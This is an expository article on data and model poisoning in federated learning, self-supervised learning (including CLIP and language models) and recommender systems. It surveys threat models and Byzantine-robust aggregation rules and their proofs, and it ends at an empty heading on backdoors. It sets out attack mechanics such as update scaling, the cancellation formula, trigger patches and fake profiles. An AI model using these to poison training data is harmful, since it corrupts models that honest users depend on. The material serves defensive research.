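# Security of federated learning, self-supervised learning and recommender systems against adversarial tampering

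## How the three systems learn and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning, self-supervised learning and recommender systems are forms of machine learning that train on material from people the operator cannot vet. In federated learning, many phones or institutions train one shared model without handing over their data. In self-supervised learning, a model trains on unlabelled images or text, often collected from the web. A recommender system ranks products, films or posts for each user from records of what people rated, clicked or bought. Anyone who owns a phone, publishes a web page or opens an account may contribute to what such a model learns. Some contributors deliberately tamper with the training material, which researchers call poisoning.

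All three systems learn by the same basic procedure. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. An attacker can poison the model without breaking into this procedure by supplying bad examples (data poisoning) or, in federated learning, bad parameter changes (model poisoning), which ordinary training then uses to update the model.

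### Federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "federated learning" and a training algorithm, federated averaging. Its motivating example was a phone keyboard model that predicts the next word. Such a model would learn best from what people really type, but that text includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning therefore keeps the data on the phone and sends the model there to be trained. Federated averaging is still the most widely used way of combining clients' model updates, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

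A round begins when the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

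$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

Equivalently, each client sends an update, the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$. A client with one hundredth of the weight can therefore multiply its update by 100 and shift the shared model by the full original update. Much of the defensive research replaces the average with an aggregation rule that is less sensitive to extreme values.

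Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can work well if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network when both had started from the same random parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

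Differences between clients' data matter more for security. One person's photos or messages do not represent everyone's, so the loss on a single client's data can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the loss over all clients. Honest updates therefore point in different directions, and the server cannot distinguish an attacker's unusual update from one sent by someone who writes in a minority language. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list this heterogeneity among the factors that make poisoning easier.

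Federated systems come in two sizes. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device training, with up to millions of mobile devices, from cross-silo training, in which the clients are organisations and usually number under a hundred. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set the upper limit for devices higher and give these typical figures:

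| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other devices, up to 10 billion | Organisations or data centres, 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most of them |
| Repeat participation | Probably once per training task | Potentially every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | Few failures |

They report that Google was already using cross-device training in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, while the proposed cross-silo uses included medical imaging and drug discovery. A dishonest client has more opportunity to interfere when there are fewer clients. One phone among hundreds of millions may get one chance to submit a bad update, or none, whereas one hospital among ten can submit one in every round and adjust it as training proceeds. However, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, think model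 poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo training, because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. Those safeguards would not stop an attacker who had already compromised a hospital's server.

An attacker's control over a client's update depends on what they can access. If they can only feed the client false examples, say by typing nonsense into the keyboard, the genuine software still computes the update. An attacker who controls the software can send any numbers, and the literature calls such a client Byzantine. Avent and colleagues note that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since altered data produces an altered update. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no proof.

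The server has no access to the data behind an update. If it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, it can read only the sum of the updates, not individual ones. A successful attack harms everyone who receives the shared model, including the clients who trained it honestly.

### Self-supervised learning

Labelled data is expensive, so developers often train in two stages. They first train an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of features, on a large unlabelled collection. In the standard pipeline that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes, they then either adjust the whole encoder on a small labelled set or keep it fixed and train a light classifier on its output.

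Contrastive learning is a common method for the first stage. In SimCLR, the version of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the program makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder must then produce similar vectors for two copies of one image and dissimilar vectors for copies of different images. The loss that enforces this, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For an input with vector $z$, a true partner $z^+$, and $N$ candidates $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of which the partner is one, a common form is

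$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(z, z^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(s(z, z_j)/\tau\right)} .$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner, so the task is like a multiple-choice question with $N$ options. An encoder that cannot tell the candidates apart gives each a probability of $1/N$ and has a loss of $\log N$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and a single rival has 0.5, the partner gets a probability of about 0.60 with $\tau = 1$ and about 0.98 with $\tau = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues trained with batches of up to 8,192 images, and at that largest size each pair has 16,382 wrong options.

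The loss does not require the encoder to find a meaningful resemblance between images. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one image tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks exploit this shortcut, and found that colour distortion was crucial for learning useful features. An attacker can create a similar shortcut by pasting a small patch onto many images, because the encoder can learn to match the images by the patch.

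CLIP, from OpenAI, applies the contrastive idea to pictures and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$, and the loss covers both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image. The trained model can classify pictures into categories it was never explicitly trained to recognise. The user encodes the category names as text, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of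 the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. Because CLIP learns from captions on the web, the people who write them influence how it classifies pictures.

Language models learn from a simpler task, predicting the next word (in practice, a word or a fragment of one). The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss for a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. McMahan and colleagues call typed text "self-labeled" because each next word serves as the label. An attacker who publishes a passage therefore supplies both the input and the answer that training will count as correct.

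Unlike a federated server, the operator of a self-supervised system holds the training data and can inspect it, but there is too much to review by hand. Spending one second on each of CLIP's 400 million pairs would take more than twelve years without sleep. There are also no labels to compare with the content. In a labelled dataset, a person or a second model can catch a picture of a dog marked "cat". An unlabelled picture with a small patch in the corner has no such mismatch, and a caption that describes its picture oddly looks like millions of other captions. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, therefore judge defences that rely on labels ineffective here. They also stress that a corrupted encoder can pass its fault to the different classifiers that other developers build on it.

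### Recommender systems

Nearest-neighbour recommendation estimates a missing rating from the ratings of similar users or of similar items, as Bell and Koren, in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, describe it. In a basic user-based version, the predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$ is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{\sum_{v} s_{uv}\, r_{vi}}{\sum_{v} s_{uv}},$$

where $v$ runs over the users most similar to $u$ who have rated $i$, $r_{vi}$ is the rating that $v$ gave, and $s_{uv}$ measures how alike the two users' past ratings are. Suppose two neighbours with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 gave a film 2 and 3 stars. The prediction is 2.4. Now an attacker opens an account, copies enough of the user's known tastes to reach a similarity of 0.9, and gives the film 5 stars. The prediction rises to 3.4.

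Matrix factorisation replaces direct comparison with learned vectors. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $\mathbf{w}_u$, each item $i$ gets a list $\mathbf{h}_i$ of the same length, and the predicted interest is their dot product, $\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{h}_i$. The developer chooses only how many numbers to use, and training determines what they stand for (*Recommender Systems*, 2023). Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, say that a number might capture a film's quirkiness or depth of character development, though many numbers have no clear meaning. They reported that the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, had shown the method to be better than classic nearest-neighbour techniques. The method was still competitive in 2021, when Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS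 on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, carefully tuned a version of it on four benchmarks and beat each rival in at least half of the comparisons.

Many services have clicks or purchases where older ones had star ratings, and a click records only interest, never dislike. *iALS++* (2021) gives a loss for this case. With equal weight on every recorded interaction it reads

$$L = \sum_{(u,i) \in S} (\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{h}_i - 1)^2 + \alpha_0 \sum_{u}\sum_{i} (\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{h}_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2\right),$$

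where $S$ holds the recorded user-item pairs, $W$ and $H$ collect all the user and item vectors, and $\alpha_0$ and $\lambda$ are weights that the developer sets. The first term pulls the score of every clicked item towards 1. On its own it would produce a useless model that predicts 1 for everything, so the second term pulls all scores towards 0, and the last keeps the vectors small.

A fake profile acts through the first term. If it clicks on ten popular items and the one the attacker wants to promote, training lowers the loss by turning the vectors of all eleven in a common direction. Honest users who like the popular items already have vectors pointing that way, so the promoted item's score rises for them too.

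The operator can inspect every account and every click but has no fact to test them against. Ratings express taste, so they can't be wrong in the way a caption can be wrong about its picture, and a fake profile may contain exactly the clicks that a real customer would have made. Detection therefore has to rely on patterns, such as many accounts that behave alike. Attacks harm users, who get worse recommendations, and honest sellers, whose products slip down the list. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, also count the platform, which loses money when users stop trusting its recommendations.

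### What an attacker wants, knows and can afford

An *untargeted* attack tries to make the model worse overall. A *targeted* attack changes the output for chosen inputs, and a *backdoor* changes it whenever a trigger is present. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier learns to label green cars as birds if they carry a small visual mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature. If the model labels every green car a bird, the attacker doesn't need to alter any pictures afterwards. Avent and colleagues treat backdoors as targeted attacks, while Shejwalkar and colleagues list them separately. Some attacks fall between these categories, such as one that ruins the model for all but a few clients. For recommenders, Wang and colleagues distinguish attempts to promote or demote particular items, typically by a vendor, from attempts to degrade the whole service, often by a rival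 platform.

They also write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another, a form that fits data poisoning generally:

$$\max_{D_M}\; A(\Theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L(\Theta;\, D \cup D_M).$$

The attacker chooses malicious data $D_M$ to maximise a score $A$, such as the rank of a product. The operator unknowingly trains the parameters $\Theta$ on both the genuine data $D$ and $D_M$. Finding the best $D_M$ exactly would require retraining the victim's model for every candidate, and the attacker rarely has that model. Many attackers therefore use a substitute model and hope that the malicious data also works on the victim's.

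The quality of the substitute depends on what the attacker knows. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker can read the model's parameters and *black-box* otherwise. Attacks on federated learning tend to be white-box because the server sends the model to its clients, although an attacker with a single phone may see only an outdated copy. Reading even that copy requires breaking into the device, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker who only falsifies local data learns neither the parameters nor the predictions of the model in training. In self-supervised learning, an attacker who plants images on the web usually does so before the model exists. Attacks on recommenders are also mostly black-box, and the service may detect and block attempts to scrape its data.

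The budget is the share of clients, training examples or accounts that the attacker controls, and research often assumes a larger one than is practical. In the earlier work on untargeted federated attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed, the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of the clients. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical ceiling for cross-device training at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which for the same app is still a million phones and 100,000 phones. These ceilings come from surveys and discussions with specialists, not a count of real attackers, and two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system. Even so, the ceilings would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the older assumptions to be realistic. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about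 recommender papers, which often let the attacker control fake users equal to 1% of the original dataset, which they call a considerable expense.

Percentages can also make a large amount of data look small. For CLIP, 0.01 per cent of the training data is 40,000 image-text pairs.

### Measures of success

The usual measure of an untargeted attack is *accuracy loss*, the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy with it. Even small losses can matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack and reaches between 78 and 82% under one. An experimenter who has trained both versions can see the gap, but a company that has trained only the poisoned one has no reason to suspect that 85% was possible.

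For targeted attacks and backdoors, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. This needs to be reported alongside accuracy on clean inputs, because a backdoor that noticeably lowers that accuracy is likely to be found.

Promotion attacks on recommenders have their own measure, the *hit ratio* at $K$. If $U$ is the set of users, $T$ the set of promoted items and $R_u$ the list of $K$ items that the system shows to user $u$, then

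$$\text{Hit ratio@}K = \frac{1}{|U|\,|T|} \sum_{u \in U} |T \cap R_u| .$$

With one promoted item, the hit ratio at $K$ is the share of users who find it in their top $K$ recommendations. If 300 of 10,000 users see it among their first ten, the hit ratio at 10 is 3%. This figure is hard to interpret without the value from before the attack, since an item that was already popular starts high. The ratio also changes only when the item crosses the cut-off for a user, so moving a product from 500th place to 11th leaves the hit ratio at 10 unchanged.

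### Proofs, experiments and field observations

A proof can cover every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented, which testing cannot do. It holds only where its assumptions hold, and Avent and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind guarantees for federated learning often fail in practice. A laboratory experiment can show that a particular attack works on a particular model, and one success refutes a claim that a defence stops everything. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one may exist. Experimenters also choose the data, the number of clients and the attacker's budget, and most who study federated learning rely on simulation because they have no access to a real fleet of phones. Observing a deployed system can show that someone attacked it, or that it responds to manipulation even with all its filters and human moderators in place. Such observation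 is poor evidence of how often attacks happen, since successful ones may go unnoticed. Unless someone runs a controlled test on the live service, it also rarely shows how the system would have behaved without the manipulation.

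## What is proved about combining updates when some clients are malicious

A server that averages its clients' updates lets any one client choose the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gave the short proof. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and an attacker who controls the last client wants the average to equal some vector $U$. The attacker sends

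$$x_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i ,$$

and the honest updates cancel out. Take four honest clients whose updates for a single parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with an average of 1.1. An attacker who wants the server to compute −3.12 sends −20, because 5 × (−3.12) − 4.4 = −20. Giving the clients unequal weights does not help, since the same calculation works for any fixed non-zero weights. Hitting an exact target requires knowing the honest updates, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send any huge number.

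### Rules that resist extreme values

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the average, both applied to each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the $n$ values that clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. In the example, the sorted values are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 1.0. The *trimmed mean* removes an equal number of values from each end and averages the rest. Removing one from each end drops −20 and 1.4, and the remaining three average 1.0. The server must remove at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, or a malicious value may remain in the average.

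*Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates and returns one of them unchanged. A simpler rule of this kind would return the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat it. Suppose one sends −20 and the other sends −3.12, the average of the other five updates. Then −3.12 is also the average of all six, and no number has a smaller total squared distance to them than their average. The server would return the second attacker's update. Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates:

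1. For each update, find the $n - f - 2$ others closest to it, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server is prepared for.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

With five clients and $f = 1$, each update has two neighbours. The honest updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 score 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.25, while −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0. The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it needs at least five clients to cover one attacker. *Multi-Krum* averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$ it returns 1.1, the average of the honest updates.

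*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that distance-based rules have a weakness in large models. The distance between two updates combines differences in every parameter. If honest updates differ by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, they lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart, and an attacker can put that whole distance into one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can shift that parameter by about $1000\sigma$. The same paper introduced *Bulyan*, which combines the two approaches. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, setting the winner aside each time, until it has $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. This reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ but requires more honest clients. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f + 3$, so it takes at least seven clients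 to tolerate one attacker.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all returned 1.0 in the example, not the honest average of 1.1, because they discount the client who sent 1.4. That client may just have unusual data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that discounting unusual data can do serious harm even without an attacker. They divided a set of handwritten digits among 16 clients, with half the images showing one digit, a quarter showing another, and so on. Each update came from a single image. Updates from the two most common digits outnumbered the rest, so Krum and two kinds of median followed them, and the model learned only those two digits. Its accuracy stopped at 75%, the two digits' share of the data. The trimmed mean was not limited to that accuracy.

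### How close a rule comes to the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common scale for these errors. Let $S$ be any group of $n - f$ clients and $\bar x_S$ the average of their updates. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for all possible updates and every such group,

$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa V_S, \qquad V_S = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in S} \|x_j - \bar x_S\|^2 .$$

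$V_S$ is the variance within the group, so a small $\kappa$ means the rule's error is small compared with the disagreement among honest clients. The inequality must hold for every group because the server does not know which clients are honest. In the example, −20 might come from an honest client with rare data, and the client that sent 1.4 might be the attacker. The honest average would then be −4.25, and an output of 1.0 would miss it by 5.25, giving a squared error equal to one third of the variance in that group. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is also one third for five clients, one of them malicious.

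With $r = f/(n-2f)$, *Fixing by Mixing* gives the following values, leaving out constant factors:

| Rule | $\kappa$ | 1 malicious client in 100 | 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.01 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.01 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

The omitted constants differ, so the columns cannot be used to rank the rules. The table does show that the trimmed mean's error vanishes as the malicious share falls towards zero. The error of Krum and the median stays comparable to the variance of the honest updates, because both rules discard most of the honest information even when almost no clients are malicious.

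Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) derived bounds with explicit constants. For 10 malicious clients in 100, their formulas put $\kappa$ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for a Multi-Krum that averages 90 updates. Multi-Krum's range is lower, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that it is better at this setting. They call this the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly adapted version.

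### What a convergence guarantee means

A convergence guarantee describes where a training run ends up after thousands of aggregations. For a bowl-shaped loss, the guarantee is that the honest clients' average loss comes within some $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Neural networks have more complicated losses, so the usual guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small. This means training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the model there may still be poor. These theorems also assume that clients send one gradient per round, whereas clients in federated averaging may take many local steps before sending an update.

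Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee of the weaker kind for Krum, assuming that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. The parameters reach a region where the gradient's length is at most $\eta(n,f)$ times the typical error of one honest update. For 100 clients of whom 20 are malicious, $\eta$ is about 36. Once the gradient is shorter than that bound, attackers can disguise their changes as the random errors of honest clients and bias Krum's choice. Bigger batches reduce these errors, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a 36-fold reduction takes about 1,300 times as many examples per update.

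Yin and colleagues asked how much accuracy the attackers cost when each of $n$ honest and malicious clients has $N$ examples from a common source. For bowl-shaped losses they showed that no method can have an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction, and that the trimmed mean achieves this rate. The term $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual benefit of pooling more clients. With 10,000 clients it equals 0.01, so a malicious share of 1% already costs about as much accuracy as the limited data does, and recruiting more clients at the same malicious share brings little further gain.

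### The breakdown point when clients' data differ

Honest clients in a federated system rarely draw from a common source. To prove anything in that case, one must limit how much their gradients can differ. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of honest clients, $L_i$ the loss on client $i$'s data and $L_{\mathcal H}$ the average of the honest losses. The clients satisfy *$(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity* if, for every setting $w$ of the parameters,

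$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal H}(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\, \|\nabla L_{\mathcal H}(w)\|^2 .$$

The variance of the honest gradients must not exceed a fixed amount, $G^2$, plus $B^2$ times the squared length of their average. $G$ accounts for the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ accounts for disagreement that grows as the model moves away from that best model.

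Earlier theory bounded the variance of client gradients by $G^2$ alone. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this assumption excludes even fitting a straight line. In their example, two clients have gradients $w$ and 0, so the average is $w/2$ and the variance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ for large enough $w$. The two-part condition still holds, with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

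Under this condition, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error once the malicious fraction reaches

$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

This is the *breakdown point*. When $B^2 = 0$, it is one half, the classical limit beyond which attackers are a majority. It falls to one third when $B^2 = 1$ and one tenth when $B^2 = 8$.

The proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose there are ten clients, one of them malicious, and $B^2 = 8$. Eight clients have an almost flat loss. The ninth has a steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the tenth has an equally steep loss with its minimum at a distant point $z$. In one situation the ninth client misreports its data, and in the other the tenth does. Every update, including those from the eight honest clients, is the same in both situations, so the server must produce the same model, and that model is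 bad in at least one of them.

The number 8 matters because the condition limits how much of the honest gradient can come from a few clients. If $f$ of the $n - f$ honest clients have the same gradient and the others have zero gradient, the variance is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared average. The condition permits this when $B^2 \ge (n-2f)/f$, which is equivalent to $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$. There are then as many attackers as honest clients with nonzero gradients. Allouah and colleagues could make the error arbitrarily large by making the other honest clients' losses flatter and moving $z$ further away.

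Below the breakdown point the error still has a floor. For losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, any algorithm that guarantees an error $\varepsilon$ must have

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\, R, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha}{1 - (2 + B^2)\,\alpha},$$

where $\alpha = f/n$ is again the malicious fraction. With 10 malicious clients in 100, $R$ is 0.125 for $B^2 = 0$, 0.2 for $B^2 = 3$ and 1 for $B^2 = 7$, and it grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 8. More training does not lower this floor.

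For the matching upper bound, Allouah and colleagues analysed gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the error after many rounds is at most $\kappa G^2 / \big(2\mu(1 - \kappa B^2)\big)$. With the smallest conceivable $\kappa$, which is $f/(n-2f)$, this is four times the lower bound ($1/2\mu$ in place of $1/8\mu$). But they knew of no rule that attains this $\kappa$ exactly. Existing rules can match the error up to a constant factor, but they lose their guarantee at a malicious share below $1/(2+B^2)$.

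In their test on handwritten digits, each client had images of a single digit, and four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The classical limit of one half cannot explain these failures, but a breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$. This match with the theory is only suggestive because they could only estimate $B$ roughly. An operator would also have trouble computing $B$, because that requires knowing which gradients are honest.

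### Momentum and mixing

Two additions improve the guarantees by reducing the differences between honest updates, which can hide an attack. Momentum averages out the random errors that arise because each client computes its gradient from a small batch. An attacker can exploit these errors by sending updates that differ only slightly from the honest ones but push the model in the same direction every round. Each push is too small to stand out, but together they carry the model off course. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this attack defeats every rule that uses only the current round's updates, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such rule, there is a bowl-shaped loss on which the error stays of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however long training lasts, where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest updates and $\mu$ is the minimum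 curvature of the loss.

Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\, g_i + \beta\, m_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the client's new gradient, and $\beta$ sets the length of the memory. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, which shrinks the random errors to about a tenth of their size but does not shrink a steady malicious push. A push that was half the size of the errors is then five times their size, and a robust rule can act on it.

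El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, had proved that momentum at the clients lowers the ratio of random error to gradient length, the ratio that limits Krum. With a plain average it makes no difference whether the clients or the server apply momentum, but with a robust rule it does, because the rule has to receive updates that are already less noisy. Karimireddy and colleagues added a proof of convergence. After $T$ rounds the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

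$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)} ,$$

which falls to zero as training continues. With 100 clients, a malicious share of 10% raises the bracket from 0.01 to 0.11, so the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many rounds.

This proof assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the set of malicious clients could change every round, the result about memoryless rules would apply to every algorithm. Clients must also take part often enough to build up a history of gradients. Hospitals in cross-silo training can do so, but a phone that takes part once has no past gradients to average.

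Momentum does not remove differences in data, since a client with unusual data differs from the others in the same way every round, just as an attacker does. *Fixing by Mixing* addresses these differences with *nearest neighbour mixing*. Before aggregation, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the five-client example, the four nearest updates to each honest update are the four honest ones, so all four become 1.1. The malicious −20 becomes −4.25, the average of −20, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum now all return 1.1, the honest average.

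In general, if a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing first gives a new coefficient

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

With mixing, the error for Krum and the median disappears as the malicious share goes to zero. When $B = 0$, the final error is of order $(f/n)\,G^2$, which matches the lower limit up to a constant. That constant matters in practice. For Krum with 100 clients, using the bound of Bareilles and colleagues, mixing lowers the guaranteed $\kappa$ from 5.9 to 0.6 when one client is malicious. When ten are malicious, the guaranteed $\kappa$ is about 6.7 with mixing and 6.6 without. Mixing may still help in that case, because these values describe only the worst case. In one experiment in *Fixing by Mixing*, with 4 malicious clients among 17, mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70%.

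An older method, bucketing, averages randomly chosen groups of updates before aggregation. It reduces the variance only on average over the random grouping, whereas the bound for mixing always holds. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing combined with momentum reaches an expected squared gradient of order $(f/n)\,G^2 + 1/\sqrt{T}$. Longer training shrinks the second term toward zero but does not reduce the first.

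### Byzantine updates and poisoned data

The results so far concern the data that honest clients hold. A model must also generalise, or perform well on new data, and how well it does so depends on whether attackers send arbitrary updates or only falsify their training data (data poisoning). In earlier experiments, models consistently generalised worse under arbitrary updates, but it was unclear whether the difference was inherent or the data-poisoning attacks were too weak. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that a gap can remain even when both kinds of attack are as strong as possible.

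A training method is $\varepsilon$-*uniformly stable* if replacing a single training example at one honest client and training again changes the expected loss on any input by at most $\varepsilon$. A stable method cannot depend heavily on individual examples, and its expected loss on new data differs from its loss on the training data by at most $\varepsilon$.

Boudou and colleagues studied a rule that averages the $n - f$ updates that agree best with one another. Let $\gamma$ be the step size, $m$ the number of examples per client and $C$ the greatest possible length of a genuine gradient. For smooth convex losses and data poisoning, the change after $T$ rounds is at most

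$$\frac{2\gamma C^2 T}{n-f} \left(f + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The attack contributes a term proportional to $f/(n-f)$, while the part with $1/m$ is present even without an attack. For Byzantine clients making up at least a third of the total, a worst case exists in which the change is at least of order

$$\gamma C^2 T \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

If 5 of 15 clients are malicious, the attack terms, ignoring constants, are 0.5 for data poisoning and 1 for Byzantine updates. If 7 are malicious, the terms are about 0.9 and 2.6.

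The gap arises because a Byzantine client can react to what it observes. In Boudou and colleagues' worst case, half the honest clients send $C$ and half send $-C$. The attackers send a somewhat larger positive number, so the rule keeps them together with the honest clients on the positive side and drops the negative side. If one example at one honest client changes, that client's update shifts slightly, and the attackers notice and switch to an update that sends the model the other way. Two almost identical training sets therefore produce very different models. A client that only poisons data has to choose its data before training starts, and its updates remain genuine gradients with norm at most $C$. Changing one honest example can then make the rule swap at most $f$ of the $n - f$ updates it averages, which accounts for the term $f/(n-f)$.

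Convergence analyses do not show this gap because they concern how accurately the server estimates the direction of each step, and in the worst case false data can spoil that estimate as badly as arbitrary updates can. Boudou and colleagues suggest that clients could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that an update was computed from data they had committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client would then be limited to data poisoning, since the committed data could still be false.

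A malicious share of one third is hundreds of times larger than the maximum shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for phones. Below one third, Boudou and colleagues prove no comparable lower bound and leave open whether the gap is more than a constant factor. In their simulation of 15 clients, the Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from 1 to 7.

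### Backdoors and the assumed number of attackers

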